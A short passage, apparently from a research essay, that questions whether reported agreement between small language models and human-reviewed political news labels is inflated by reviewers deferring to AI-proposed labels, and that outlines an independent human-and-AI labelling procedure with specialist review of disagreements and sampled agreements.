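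Chatrath, Lotif and Raza (2024) reported in *Fact or Fiction?* that small open models matched human-reviewed labels of political news between 75% and 89% of the time. But language models had first proposed those labels by majority vote, and people then reviewed them. If the reviewers deferred to the proposed labels, as Recchia and colleagues' participants often deferred to an AI, the comparison partly measured the models' agreement with themselves.

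More recent AI judges can catch mistakes that specialists miss, as one did in Wilde and colleagues' test. A developer can use this ability without assuming the AI is neutral. People and the AI would judge each claim separately, and a specialist would review the claims they disagree on. This would expose many errors that only the people or only the AI make. To look for errors they share, the specialist would also have to check a sample of the claims they agree on.
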